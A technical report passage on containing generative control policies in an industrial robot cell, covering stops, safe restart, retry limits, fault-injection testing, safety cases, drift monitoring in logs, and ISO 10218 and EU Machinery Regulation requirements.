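Setting down a suspended load is safer than holding it up, but it takes time. Lowering a bracket by 30 cm at 0.25 m/s takes 1.2 seconds, and a worker can walk 1.9 metres in that time. If the worker is already at the separation distance, the arm has to stop immediately and keep its grip. Setting the load down is an option when the stop has another cause, such as a failing camera, but even then it may not be possible. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that needs a suitable surface, and a clear way to reach it, before it can set down a mug.

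*ARC-2* (2026) proposes a sequence for such cases. The robot slows down, continues its current action until it reaches a safe intermediate state, such as a load set down at the nearest safe point, and hands over control. If the handover takes too long, the robot makes a category 1 or 2 stop. A breach of a hard safety limit may require a category 0 stop at any moment. The sequence has a gap if a generative policy controls the robot, because the policy would still be steering until the robot reaches the safe state. In the bracket cell, a fixed routine in the robot controller should lower the bracket while the safety controller enforces the usual limits.

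### Robots that fall without power

Conventional machines are *fail-passive*, meaning that they become safe when they lose power. A walking humanoid falls when it loses power, so its safe state depends on a working balance controller. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August 2026 study from Siemens, calls the lack of any certified way to reach and hold that state the *fail-passive gap*.

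To locate the gap, the researchers built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved a one-inch cube in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop message over a wireless link. Software on the robot's ordinary onboard computer received the message and triggered the balance controller to bring the robot to a standing halt. After every stop, the robot stayed still until a person reset the system.

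The failure rates in the study come from a Siemens example for a conventional machine:

| Part of the safety function | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 |
| Evaluation | 5.0 |
| Power cut by two switches | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 |

That total is about 7% of the upper limit for PL e, the highest performance level. On the humanoid, the balance controller replaces the two switches. Nobody has a failure rate for this controller, so the function as a whole has no performance level. The researchers did not recalculate the other rows for their own cell, and they do not claim certification for the complete robot.

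They did measure or specify how long each step takes:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Safety input responds | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller evaluates | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before a watchdog stops the robot |
| Robot receives the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standing halt | 300–1,000 ms |

The study's worst case of about 1.1 seconds matches the sum only if the wireless message takes its usual 39 milliseconds. With the watchdog's 192 milliseconds, the total is 1.27 seconds, during which a person walks 2.0 metres. The light curtain would have to stand at least that far from the robot, plus an allowance for reaching through the curtain and for the robot's movement towards it, which makes the distance longer than the short side of the cell.

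The researchers cut communication in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand in all 12 trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve trials are too few to rule out a fall in more than one stop out of five. The researchers left the full stopping-distance curve, false alarms and the effect of lost messages to later work.

The study also explains that a harder stop may be worse because a sudden halt can push the robot beyond what its balance controller can correct. If the stop message arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down first. The stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride the message arrives, and the separation distance has to allow for the longest stopping time. The study tentatively compares the halt to category 1, but a stop that ends with the power on fits category 2 better.

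A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active balance. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026, citing Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, that the industry could not agree on what counts as a humanoid. The standard therefore covers any such robot that may fall when it loses power, including two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled machines. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and at the time of the report more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it, aiming to publish in about May 2028. Sipes (2026) writes in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* that the standard has "been developed", but by Franklin's account it is unfinished. Until it is published, buyers have no dedicated standard for how a balancing robot stops and should keep people out of the area where it could fall.

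### Exit states approved in advance

A robot may also have to stop when nothing is broken and nobody is in danger, for example when a quality manager withdraws approval for a policy version while the arm is holding a bracket over the tray. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, treats this as a separate case because an action can be safe but unauthorised. Gill-Lakhowal argues that engineers should define approved exit states beforehand, since stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks. Some exits may already exist in a factory's machine states under PackML, a convention from packaging lines, or ISA-88, a standard for batch processes. Engineers still have to verify that these exits cover every action the robot can take.

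The case for doing this in advance is stronger with a generative policy. A taught program has numbered steps, and a technician can write an exit for each one. A policy's movement has no such steps, and asking the policy for its own exit would leave the decision with the model whose authority has just ended. The exit therefore has to depend on what the sensors measure at that moment:

| Measured state | A person is too close | Authorisation ends and nobody is near |
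|---|---|---|
| Gripper empty | Category 2 stop | Category 1 stop |
| Bracket in the air | Category 2 stop, grip stays closed | Fixed routine puts the bracket in a reject box, then category 1 stop |
| Bracket resting in the tray | Category 2 stop, grip stays closed | Gripper opens and rises 5 cm, then category 1 stop |
| Safety limit exceeded | Category 0 stop, spring keeps the grip closed | The same |

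The routine for the reject box has to start from wherever the policy left the arm, and the direct path may pass through the bin. If the robot controller cannot find a clear route, the arm should make a category 1 stop where it is and call a technician. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording who approved each exit, how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors, and what authority the robot had throughout the action. The specification should give the time to reach the motors as a number, because if a withdrawal deletes only the policy's future chunks, an arm executing eight actions of 0.1 seconds each may keep moving for another 0.8 seconds.

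### Restarting without old commands

A taught program can often continue from the line where it stopped. After a protective stop, a generative policy has to start from a new observation, because the scene may have changed since the policy generated its action chunk. If the arm stops with six actions left and the worker puts the new tray 5 cm further to the right, the remaining actions could release a bracket onto the tray's edge. At 1 m/s, they could move the arm 60 cm before the policy reacted to the change.

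Commands from before the stop may remain in several places. The policy computer may hold the rest of the chunk, the network may still be delivering another, and the robot controller may have calculated setpoints ahead of the arm. If the controller keeps advancing its setpoint during a category 2 stop, the arm may lurch forward to catch up when the stop ends. The policy may also keep images from before the stop in its short history of observations. The robot controller should discard the old commands when the arm stops rather than when it restarts, so that it has none to execute if the stop is released by accident.

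For the bracket cell, the specification could require this sequence:

1. At the stop, the robot controller deletes all waiting actions and sets its target to the measured joint angles. The policy computer clears its history.
2. The safety controller confirms that the cause of the stop has gone and that the worker is far enough away.
3. The cameras take new images, and a program compares the tray and gripper with its record of the task.
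4. The policy samples a new chunk. The robot controller rejects any chunk based on images from before step 2.
5. The arm moves at no more than 0.25 m/s for the first chunk.

The same sequence should apply when a braking filter has held the arm still for longer than the chunk's expiry time.

The comparison in step 3 matters because the arm's position is a poor guide to the state of the work. Another survey with the main title *Physical AI*, subtitled *Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), describes a robot whose grip slips while it is opening a vial. The cap may have moved and the threads may be partly undone, so returning the arm to its earlier position does not restore the vial's earlier state. The survey recommends storing verified results outside the policy's temporary memory and checking them against the scene before the first new command. In the bracket cell, a record that the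 tray was half full would be wrong as soon as the worker swapped the tray.

*CarryOn* (2026) describes a working version of the new observation. Its program suspends the vision-language-action model, moves the arm to a position with a good view, locates the target and picks it up again. It checks how far the gripper has closed before the robot continues. If this recovery fails, the program tries to move the arm to a fallback position, then resumes the model even if that move also fails. A factory cell should stay stopped in that case.

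Whether a person has to confirm the restart depends on why the arm stopped and whether somebody could be out of the sensors' sight:

| Cause of the stop in the bracket cell | Restart |
|---|---|
| The worker came close and has left | Automatic, if the scanner covers every place where a person could stand |
| A camera image was out of date | Automatic after new images arrive |
| The arm touched something unexpected | A person inspects the cell and confirms |
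| A part fell or the gripper holds the wrong object | A person removes it and confirms |
| Emergency stop, exceeded safety limit or movement during standstill | A person finds the cause and confirms |

Hartmann and colleagues list a start and restart interlock with a reset function among the additions in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1. The reset button should be outside the arm's reach, in a place with a full view of the cell. Pressing it should only permit a restart, and a separate command should start the motion. Unlike with a taught program, the person who confirms a policy's restart does not know where the arm will go next, which is another reason for the slow first chunk.

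*Leveraging OS-Level Primitives for Robotic Action Management* (2025) also makes the restart depend on the fault. Its system does not restart the robot after excessive torque but does restart it after a collision. That would be wrong near people, because in the bracket cell the arm may have hit the worker. Before restarting, the system moves the arm back by combining its recorded movements into a shorter route. This route may cross space the arm has not passed through, so the safety controller has to check it like any other movement.

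### Capping stop-and-resume loops

If nothing in the scene changes after a stop, the policy may sample much the same movement again and trigger the same limit. An empty box between the bin and the tray could keep the arm starting and stopping for hours. The arm could hit somebody on any of these attempts, and workers may start to ignore an arm that moves briefly and stops.

Such a loop appears in the log as repeated stops with the same cause at nearly the same position, with no bracket placed between them. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) detects a similar pattern using a learned estimate of task progress that ranges from 0 to 1. Its program starts a recovery only if progress has stalled for some time and the recent motion of the arm and gripper permits an intervention. Otherwise, it checks again at the end of the next action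 chunk. The bracket cell can measure progress more simply, by using a camera to count the brackets in the tray.

Sensor errors can also cause a loop. If the worker stands about 49 cm from a stopped arm, small measurement errors may make the safety controller switch between allowing and forbidding the restart several times a second. The restart distance should therefore be larger than the stopping distance. An arm that restarts at 0.25 m/s needs 70 cm of separation in any case, and the controller can also wait until the worker has been more than 70 cm away for a full second.

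A few attempts are reasonable, because random sampling may produce a different route. If each new sample had an independent 50% chance of getting past the obstacle, three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time, and further attempts could add at most 12.5 percentage points. *Physical AI*, the survey with the vial example, recommends that a recovery change whatever caused the failure. It also advises setting limits on force, travel, retries and time, and having the robot stop or ask for help when it reaches one.

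*DiMuRe* (2026) sets one budget of physical steps for the entire task, including recovery. A single budget stops a robot that keeps alternating between two kinds of failure, even if it would never exhaust a separate retry limit for either one.

The bracket cell could allow three stops in a row with no bracket placed between them, and 60 seconds of movement for a placement that normally takes ten. When the arm reaches either limit, it makes a category 1 stop and waits for a person. Routine tray swaps would not reach the stop limit, because the robot places about 18 brackets between them. Only a bracket that the camera has confirmed in the tray should reset the counters. The counters should run outside the policy computer, because otherwise a crash and reboot would reset them and give the robot three more attempts.

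## Testing the containment layer and keeping it valid after updates

Before anyone works beside the bracket cell, its builder has to show through testing that the containment layer's limits hold for every stream of commands the robot controller's interface accepts, whatever policy produces it.

The interface therefore needs an exact definition. In the bracket cell, it might accept time-stamped chunks of up to eight joint targets and reject anything malformed, out of range or more than 500 milliseconds old. The claim then covers every sequence of valid chunks, including those no trained policy would send. Running the real policy is a poor way to test this, because a good policy might work for a month without driving the arm toward the front edge at full speed, so the position limit would go untested.

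### Replacing the policy with a command generator

To test the containment layer, engineers replace the policy with a program that sends extreme and random commands. An experiment by Thumm and Althoff illustrates how a bad controller can test a safety shield much more severely than a fully trained one. A person blocked the robot's best path while an agent learned by trial and error to reach its goal. Without the shield, the agent hit the person in almost every episode of the first half of training, and in about a quarter of episodes after that. The shield prevented all safety-critical collisions.

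Random commands alone are too mild a test because they largely cancel out. If each command moves the gripper 10 cm in a random direction, after 100 commands it is typically only about a metre from where it started. Testing every combination is impossible, because six joints that can each go forward, go back or stand still allow 729 possible actions and about $8 \times 10^{22}$ chunks of eight actions.

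*On the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots* (2022) distinguishes testers that explore action sequences without reacting to events from testers that choose each action from the current state. The bracket cell needs both. A random generator may find a sequence nobody thought of. A state-dependent tester reads the arm's position and commands full speed towards the nearest limit. The state-dependent tester should also open the gripper in mid-swing and send a burst of old chunks just after a stop.

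People can be as unpredictable as the policy. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes a method by Huck and colleagues that treats hazard analysis as a search. It generates test cases in simulation to find unexpected human actions that lead to a hazard. The builder can run such a search first, then reproduce the worst cases in the real cell with a dummy.

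### Four tests in order

The tests run from the cheapest to the most realistic, so that engineers find a wiring mistake on paper rather than when the arm hits the test dummy.

| Step | What the engineers do | Pass criterion in the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Trace every hazard to a safeguard, and every safety function to its hardware | No safety function needs the policy computer, and the failure rates of each function's parts add up to less than one in a million per hour |
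| Fault injection | Cause one fault at a time while the generator drives the arm | No limit is exceeded in any run |
| Stopping measurement | Trigger stops at full speed, load and reach | From 2 m/s, the arm stands still within 0.95 seconds and 1.10 metres |
| Whole-cell test | Move a dummy towards the arm while the generator drives it | The arm stands still before the dummy reaches it |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 gives the builder better data for the *design review*. According to Hartmann and colleagues, robot makers now have to document the performance level (PL), failure rate and response time of each safety function. An annex lists ways to verify each requirement. The reviewer should also check the robot's class, because the standard requires PL d for most robots but only PL b for Class I. Class I covers arms with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed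 of up to 0.25 m/s. PL b allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures as PL d.

A claim of independence needs a physical test as well as a review. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. In the bracket cell, the equivalent test is to unplug the policy computer while the arm is moving and then push the dummy up to the table.

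*Fault injection* means causing faults on purpose to see how the system reacts. The bracket cell needs at least these four:

| Fault | How to cause it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sensor | Unplug the scanner while the arm moves at 1 m/s | The arm stands still within 0.55 seconds and 35 cm |
| Frozen computer | Suspend the policy program in the middle of a chunk | The arm starts to brake within 500 milliseconds, and at once if the dummy comes too close |
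| Wrong payload | Put a 3 kg weight in the bin | The arm stops over the bin without exceeding 0.25 m/s |
| Late message | Delay the safety messages a little more in each run | The reaction time stays within 0.15 seconds, even just before the watchdog trips |

The most dangerous delay is one just short of the watchdog's limit, because the reaction time has grown but nothing has triggered a stop. In the Siemens humanoid cell, the watchdog allowed about 150 milliseconds more than a wireless message normally took. If the worker and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, they get 40 cm closer in that extra time. The separation distance therefore has to account for the watchdog's limit, not the usual delay. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the study of that cell, labels every value in its timing budget as specified, configured or measured. Builders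 should do the same, because a figure from a data sheet may not hold in their own cell. The study also describes plans for separate intrusion tests during walking, picking up and setting down. Tests of the bracket cell should likewise introduce each fault once with the gripper empty, once with a bracket in the air and once during release.

An injected fault may also fail to take effect. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned policies, one of them a diffusion model, on six simulated tasks. It used eight types of fault, including delayed commands and a gripper that opens too early. For each run, the program first checks whether the fault occurred. Only 63 of the 74 combinations of task, policy and fault produced valid evidence, and a tester who skipped this check might have counted the other 11 as passes. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task despite a safety violation,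 so task completion does not show that a run was safe. EAST exposed policies to safety challenges about as often as a random choice of valid faults did, but it had broader coverage and kept records that allow others to replay a run.

Automation makes it practical to repeat each fault many times. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes a test setup for a surgical robot. Without human help, the setup chooses the faults, injects them, and starts and stops the robot. It stores each fault with the robot's path and the errors the system detected.

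The filter on the policy side gets no credit in the risk assessment, but the same faults can show how it will behave on a bad day. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, compared filters on a simulated humanoid. The table gives the number of time steps in which the robot was in collision:

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
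|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |

With five obstacles, the filters' results were indistinguishable. The potential field had the fewest collisions when the obstacle data arrived late, although it had performed worst in crowded conditions. The ranking may be partly chance, because the preprint covers a single benchmark case and the sliding-mode filter oddly did better with 30 obstacles than with 15. Still, it would be unwise to choose a filter based on its results under clean conditions.

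The *stopping measurement* checks two values that the cell borrows from Parma and colleagues, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a braking deceleration of 2.5 m/s². Both are assumptions until someone measures them on this arm with this gripper. A high-speed camera and the safety controller should share one clock so that engineers can see how long each step took. Engineers should use the longest reading, not the average, and repeat the measurement at fixed intervals. If wear reduced the deceleration to 1.2 m/s², the separation distance at 1 m/s would rise from 1.48 to 2.39 metres.

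In the *whole-cell test*, the dummy moves along a rail towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, with a hand that can swing forward at 2 m/s. The separation formula predicts a gap of 25 cm when the arm comes to rest. A smaller gap means something has used up part of the margin, and the engineers need to find the cause before they pass the cell. The dummy should also approach bent over behind the bin, where the scanner may not detect it. If the cell relies on gentle contact, a force gauge takes the place of the worker's hand. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has an annex on these measurements.

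### What clean runs can prove

Suppose the dummy test runs 100 times without a failure. If the containment layer fails in a share $p$ of such runs, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 100 clean runs only show that the failure rate is below about 3%.

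A few runs are still useful because many mistakes cause a failure nearly every time. A handful of runs will probably expose a wrong gripper length or two swapped wires. A fault that shows up in one run out of 20 takes about 60 runs to find with 95% confidence. Sixty runs per fault would be a reasonable target for an automated test.

This method is impractical for rare hardware failures. The same calculation over time gives $T = 3/\lambda$ for 95% confidence, where $\lambda$ is the permitted failure rate and $T$ is the failure-free time needed. For PL d, $\lambda$ is one in a million per hour, so $T$ is 3 million hours, or about 340 years for one robot running continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood give the same figure, and 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence. One dangerous failure during the test would raise the 95% requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

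Faster testing does not help enough. The bracket cell makes about 20 protective stops an hour. A test rig that triggered one every ten seconds would accumulate stops 18 times as fast, but the test would still take 19 years.

A fleet of 3,000 identical cells would accumulate 3 million hours in six weeks, but Ladkin and Littlewood explain that such a record counts only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones and no failure has gone unnoticed. They apply this to a client whose operating system has run for about 100 million hours without a relevant failure, and conclude that the record generally doesn't establish the system's reliability in a new use. Both conditions are especially hard to meet with a generative policy. The policy produces the positions and speeds that the safety controller has to check, so their distribution changes whenever someone retrains the policy.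 A failed safety function may also go unnoticed until it is needed.

Fixing each fault and testing again doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet their target would take about 340,000 years. Their target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, is 10,000 times stricter than PL d, so robot builders face an easier task, but it is still too hard to achieve by testing alone.

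### Putting the evidence into a safety case

The argument that failures are rare has to come from the architecture, meaning the two channels, the known failure rates of the components and the diagnostics that detect a failed channel. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that knowing a system's internals is rarely enough by itself either. Engineers therefore combine the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that breaks a claim into parts and links each part to the evidence for it.

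The safety argument for the bracket cell could make four claims. The risk assessment supports the first, that the limits are strict enough to protect the worker. The PL calculation and the fault injection support the second, that the safety controller enforces those limits reliably. The measurements support the third, that the arm stops as fast as the formula assumes. The design review and the command generator support the fourth, that nothing the policy computer sends can change or bypass the limits. None of these claims relies on the policy's success rate. If an assessor finds that rate in the argument, part of the safety case depends on the model.

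UL 4600 is the best-known standard for such arguments. UL's *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* describes it as a basis for safety cases for autonomous vehicles, including those that use machine learning and non-deterministic algorithms. For robots, the article instead refers to UL 3115, which covers the safety of AI-based products, and to the SIL 2 and PL d safety levels. Robot builders can still use UL 4600's safety-case method. UL sells assessments against these documents, so it has a commercial interest in promoting them.

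Fraunhofer IKS's *Automated Safety Verification for Industrial Robots*, a page advertising the German institute's services, warns that the cost of proving safety can make new applications uneconomic. The institute offers generative AI that identifies hazards, derives requirements and drafts the safety case, while keeping human experts involved. Such a tool could save a lot of routine work. But the distance rule that Huang, Zhang and colleagues derived with a language model left out how far a person walks while the arm brakes, and such an omission is easy to overlook in a well-written document.

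### Which updates reopen the claim

An update reopens the claim if it changes something that one of the four parts depends on.

| Update | Effect on the containment claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New policy weights | Stays intact if the interface is unchanged | Check the safety settings, then a supervised trial run |
| New filter version | Stays intact if the filter has no safety credit and cannot change the limits | The same |
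| New task | Reopens the limits | Risk assessment, then tests of every limit that changes |
| New gripper | Reopens the limits and the stopping distances | Risk assessment, payload fault, stopping measurement, dummy test |
| New safety settings or controller software | Reopens the limits or their enforcement | Design review, fault injection, dummy test |

New *policy weights* are the simplest case, because the command generator has already sent worse commands than the new model is likely to produce. Engineers still have to confirm that the interface is the same. If the old policy sent joint positions and the new one sends joint speeds, the controller accepts a kind of command that nobody has tested. The risk assessment may also rely on an unstated assumption about how the policy behaves. If gentle contact is acceptable because the arm touches a hand about once a month, a new policy that touches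 one ten times a day can stay within every limit and still be unacceptable.

An operator can give a vision-language-action model a *new task* by typing a sentence, so the term needs a careful definition. The builder should define a task by its physical elements, rather than by the wording of the instruction: the workpieces, the tool, the fixtures and the places where people stand. "Fill the tray from the left" changes nothing that matters for safety, but "also pack the blades" does. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new ISO 10218-2 expands the list of activities to consider in the risk assessment from 10 to 22, and that the list now includes changes to the application and software integration.

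A new gripper affects several limits. If it is longer than the old one, the safety controller underestimates the gripper tip's speed until someone updates the tool length. If it weighs 3 kg instead of 1.5 kg, the speed limit for a trapped hand falls from 0.36 to 0.33 m/s.

New safety settings can come from a well-meant analysis. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a camera to track where people spend time in a cell, then proposes new safety zones and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and floor space. These records are useful for planning, but they don't show everywhere a person could go. If a factory reduced the protection behind a table because nobody had stood there for three months, a technician who went there in the fourth month would be at risk.

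The cell can enforce part of this automatically. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes checksums for safety settings. A checksum is a short code that changes if any setting changes. The robot controller could block a new policy from starting unless the checksum matches the one in the approved safety case.

This is why containment can make retrained models faster to approve. Suppose the four tests stop production for five days, and the check after a weight update takes two hours. A factory that retrains every month would lose 60 days a year if the claim had to be tested again for each new model, but only 24 hours if the claim still holds. Without containment, the factory would lose even more time, because the evidence about the old weights would not apply to the new ones. Whether the law treats an update as a substantial modification is a separate question.

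### What the logs should record

For each intervention by the filter or the safety controller, the log should record which limit triggered and by how much, the policy's command, any command the filter put in its place, the sensor readings and their age, and how the arm stopped. It should also record the versions of the policy, the filter and the safety settings. With these entries, an engineer can replay the command and find out whether a new policy version or a dirty scanner caused the stop. The log should be kept on a separate computer from the policy, because people need it most when the policy computer crashes.

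Engineers can also use these entries to check the drives' braking without a separate test. Every protective stop gives a stopping time, and a gradual rise in these times would show that the drives are slowing the arm less quickly. The mechanical brakes still need their own test, since an ordinary category 2 stop doesn't use them.

A rising intervention rate can reveal that the policy no longer fits its surroundings. Its weights may be unchanged, but perhaps someone has knocked the camera or the brackets come from a new supplier. Total lost time is too crude a measure for this. In the factory described in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, a protective zone that the system recalculated every 0.1 seconds added 11% to production time. If such a figure rose to 15%, the reason could be the robot or simply more people walking past. The log should therefore count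 each cause separately:

| What becomes more frequent | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stops because a person is too close | People's habits or the layout have changed |
| Commands beyond a position or speed limit | The policy has drifted, or a camera has moved |
| Payload stops | Different parts, or foreign objects in the bin |
| Message timeouts | A network or computer fault |

Chance makes these numbers fluctuate. Suppose the robot places 2,500 brackets a shift and normally exceeds a position limit twice per 1,000 placements, or five times a shift. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would go off at 12. If the rate doubled, a single shift would reach 12 only about 30% of the time. Over a week of five shifts, the normal count is 25 and the alarm threshold is 40, which a doubled rate would reach more than 90% of the time. Weekly counts therefore detect drift better, but a sudden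 jump after an update deserves attention the same day.

The filter's corrections should be counted separately from protective stops, because a good filter can make drift in the policy hard to see. If the policy commands twice as many unsafe movements and the filter corrects them all, the number of protective stops stays the same, but the cell depends more on software that has no safety rating.

A falling rate of stops can also be a warning. If position-limit stops drop from five a shift to none, the policy may have improved, someone may have widened the limit, or the stop function may have failed. A short test at the start of each shift, in which the generator deliberately commands the arm past the limit with nobody near, can show whether the stop function still works.

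## Checking what current law and standards already require

Besides testing whether the containment layer works, the builder has to show that the bracket cell complies with the law. The main machinery rules in Europe and the United States do not mention generative control policies, so the builder has to work out which general rules apply to them.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO and the national standards bodies cannot make law. In the EU, the law states what a machine must achieve, and standards describe one way to achieve it. For example, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires builders to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, but it gives no distances or speeds, which a standard can supply. Once the EU cites that standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine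 built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Following the standard remains voluntary. If the Official Journal cites the standard with the separation formula, a builder who keeps the arm 1.48 metres from the worker at 1 m/s can point to the standard to show compliance. A builder who uses a check that accounts for the arm's direction, and so keeps only 1.13 metres, may also comply, but must demonstrate in the technical file that the shorter distance meets the legal requirement.

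The presumption applies only to the edition that the Official Journal cites. Builders should therefore check that it cites the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 under the new regulation, not the directive it replaces. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an August 2026 article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the regulation yet. If work on a standard stalls, the European Commission can adopt *common specifications*, which carry the same presumption.

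In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 obliges employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the agency that enforces the Act, has no regulation specifically for robots. It relies on this general duty and on rules about guarding machines and isolating their power during maintenance. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American adoption of ISO 10218:2025, is not binding, but OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that the industry knew of a hazard and had a feasible remedy. The employer needs no federal approval before starting the bracket cell, and has the same duty whether a technician or a policy determines the arm's path.

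### What ISO 10218 requires when a policy controls the arm

The full texts of ISO 10218:2025 and R15.06-2025 are for sale only, so public knowledge of them comes largely from previews and second-hand accounts:

| Content of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 | Basis for the statement | Consequence for an arm with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sections on speed monitoring, motion limits, protective stops, SSM and PFL | ISO's free preview | The builder can use all of them, because none depends on how the robot plans its movements |
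| More than 20 safety functions in a robot, up from just a few | Account by Nelson Shea, a member of the committee | More of the containment layer comes with the arm |
| PL d for most robots, PL b for small and slow ones | Comparison of the two editions by Hartmann and colleagues | The policy cannot perform these functions itself |
| A documented failure rate and response time for each safety function | The same comparison | The builder can calculate the reliability and the stopping distance of the whole cell |

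The introduction and headings in ISO's preview do not mention learned policies, but a clause in the full text may still affect them. According to Nelson Shea, the builder has to assess the task program as part of the robot application, so the builder presumably has to assess a learned policy too.

ISO 10218 sets demanding requirements for safety functions, but the risk assessment determines which of them a cell needs. Suppose an assessor accepts 10,000 placements in which the gripper stayed below chest height as proof that the cell needs no height limit. By the $3/n$ rule for clean runs, the gripper could still rise above chest height as often as once in about 3,300 placements, or about once every nine hours at one placement every ten seconds. The published headings don't specifically rule out this shortcut. The standard therefore makes a containment layer reliable once the assessor has asked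 for one, but it probably doesn't oblige the assessor to treat the policy as unpredictable.

### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. There is no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG. Machines that a manufacturer placed on the market under the old directive before that date may stay on the market.

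The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which includes a company that builds a machine for its own use. An arm without a gripper or a task usually counts as *partly completed machinery*, so the company that turns it into a bracket cell is responsible for the finished cell. The company remains responsible if it sells the cell without the policy, because a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application already counts as machinery.

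Section 1.2.1 of the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III comes closest to a containment mandate. It prohibits control systems from causing a machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The rule applies only to machines that both have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy.

The rule specifies an outcome but not how to achieve it. Its wording doesn't require a separate safety controller or a performance level, so a builder could try to comply by training the policy well. It also doesn't cover speed or force, so a gripper that hits the worker's head at 2 m/s on its way to the tray has arguably stayed within both its task and its movement space.

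The rule also covers departures from the task that motion limits cannot catch. A robot that lays a knife in the tray has left its defined task, even if it stayed within its position and speed limits. The feeder slot that only fits brackets would help the builder comply.

Annex III also contains requirements for machines in general, whether or not their software learns. Several of them match parts of the containment layer:

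| Requirement in Annex III | Section | Counterpart in the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|
| Faults and errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations | 1.2.1 | The safety controller stops the arm whatever the policy commands |
| Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase | 1.2.1 | The policy computer can read the limits but not change them |
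| A machine restarts automatically only if this creates no hazard | 1.2.3 | The arm restarts by itself only if the scanner covers every place where a person could stand |
| A stop that leaves the power on has to be monitored and maintained | 1.2.4.2 | The safety controller monitors the standstill after a category 2 stop |
| A lost network connection does not lead to a hazardous situation | 1.2.6 | The arm stops if a policy on a remote server stops responding |
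| The machine can identify the software it needs to operate safely | 1.1.9 | The log records the versions of the safety software and settings |

The requirement on logic errors matters most. If a badly sampled chunk counts as a logic error, the builder has to ensure that even the worst chunk creates no hazard, and only an independent layer can do this convincingly. Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to prevent hazardous situations in general, so a builder probably could not avoid this duty by arguing that the program ran as designed and a bad sample is therefore not an error.

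Under Annex III, a builder who cannot fully meet an objective because of the state of the art must come as close to it as possible. This allowance would hardly excuse a bracket cell without containment, because the necessary hardware is on the market. The regulation therefore comes close to requiring containment, but an authority would have to derive that duty from several general clauses.

Section 1.2.1 also requires that the machine be able to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must provide for keeping the data for a year.

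Authorities can request source code or programming logic from the technical documentation if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that is unambiguous and understandable to humans. Neural network weights do not fit this definition, but an inspector can read the safety controller's program, which determines whether the arm stops.

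### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Manufacturers of most machines assess conformity themselves and affix the CE marking. *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, lists six higher-risk categories in Part A of Annex I that require the involvement of an outside assessor, known as a *notified body*. Two of these categories cover safety functions that depend on self-evolving behaviour and machine learning, one for components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the outside assessment covers only that system.

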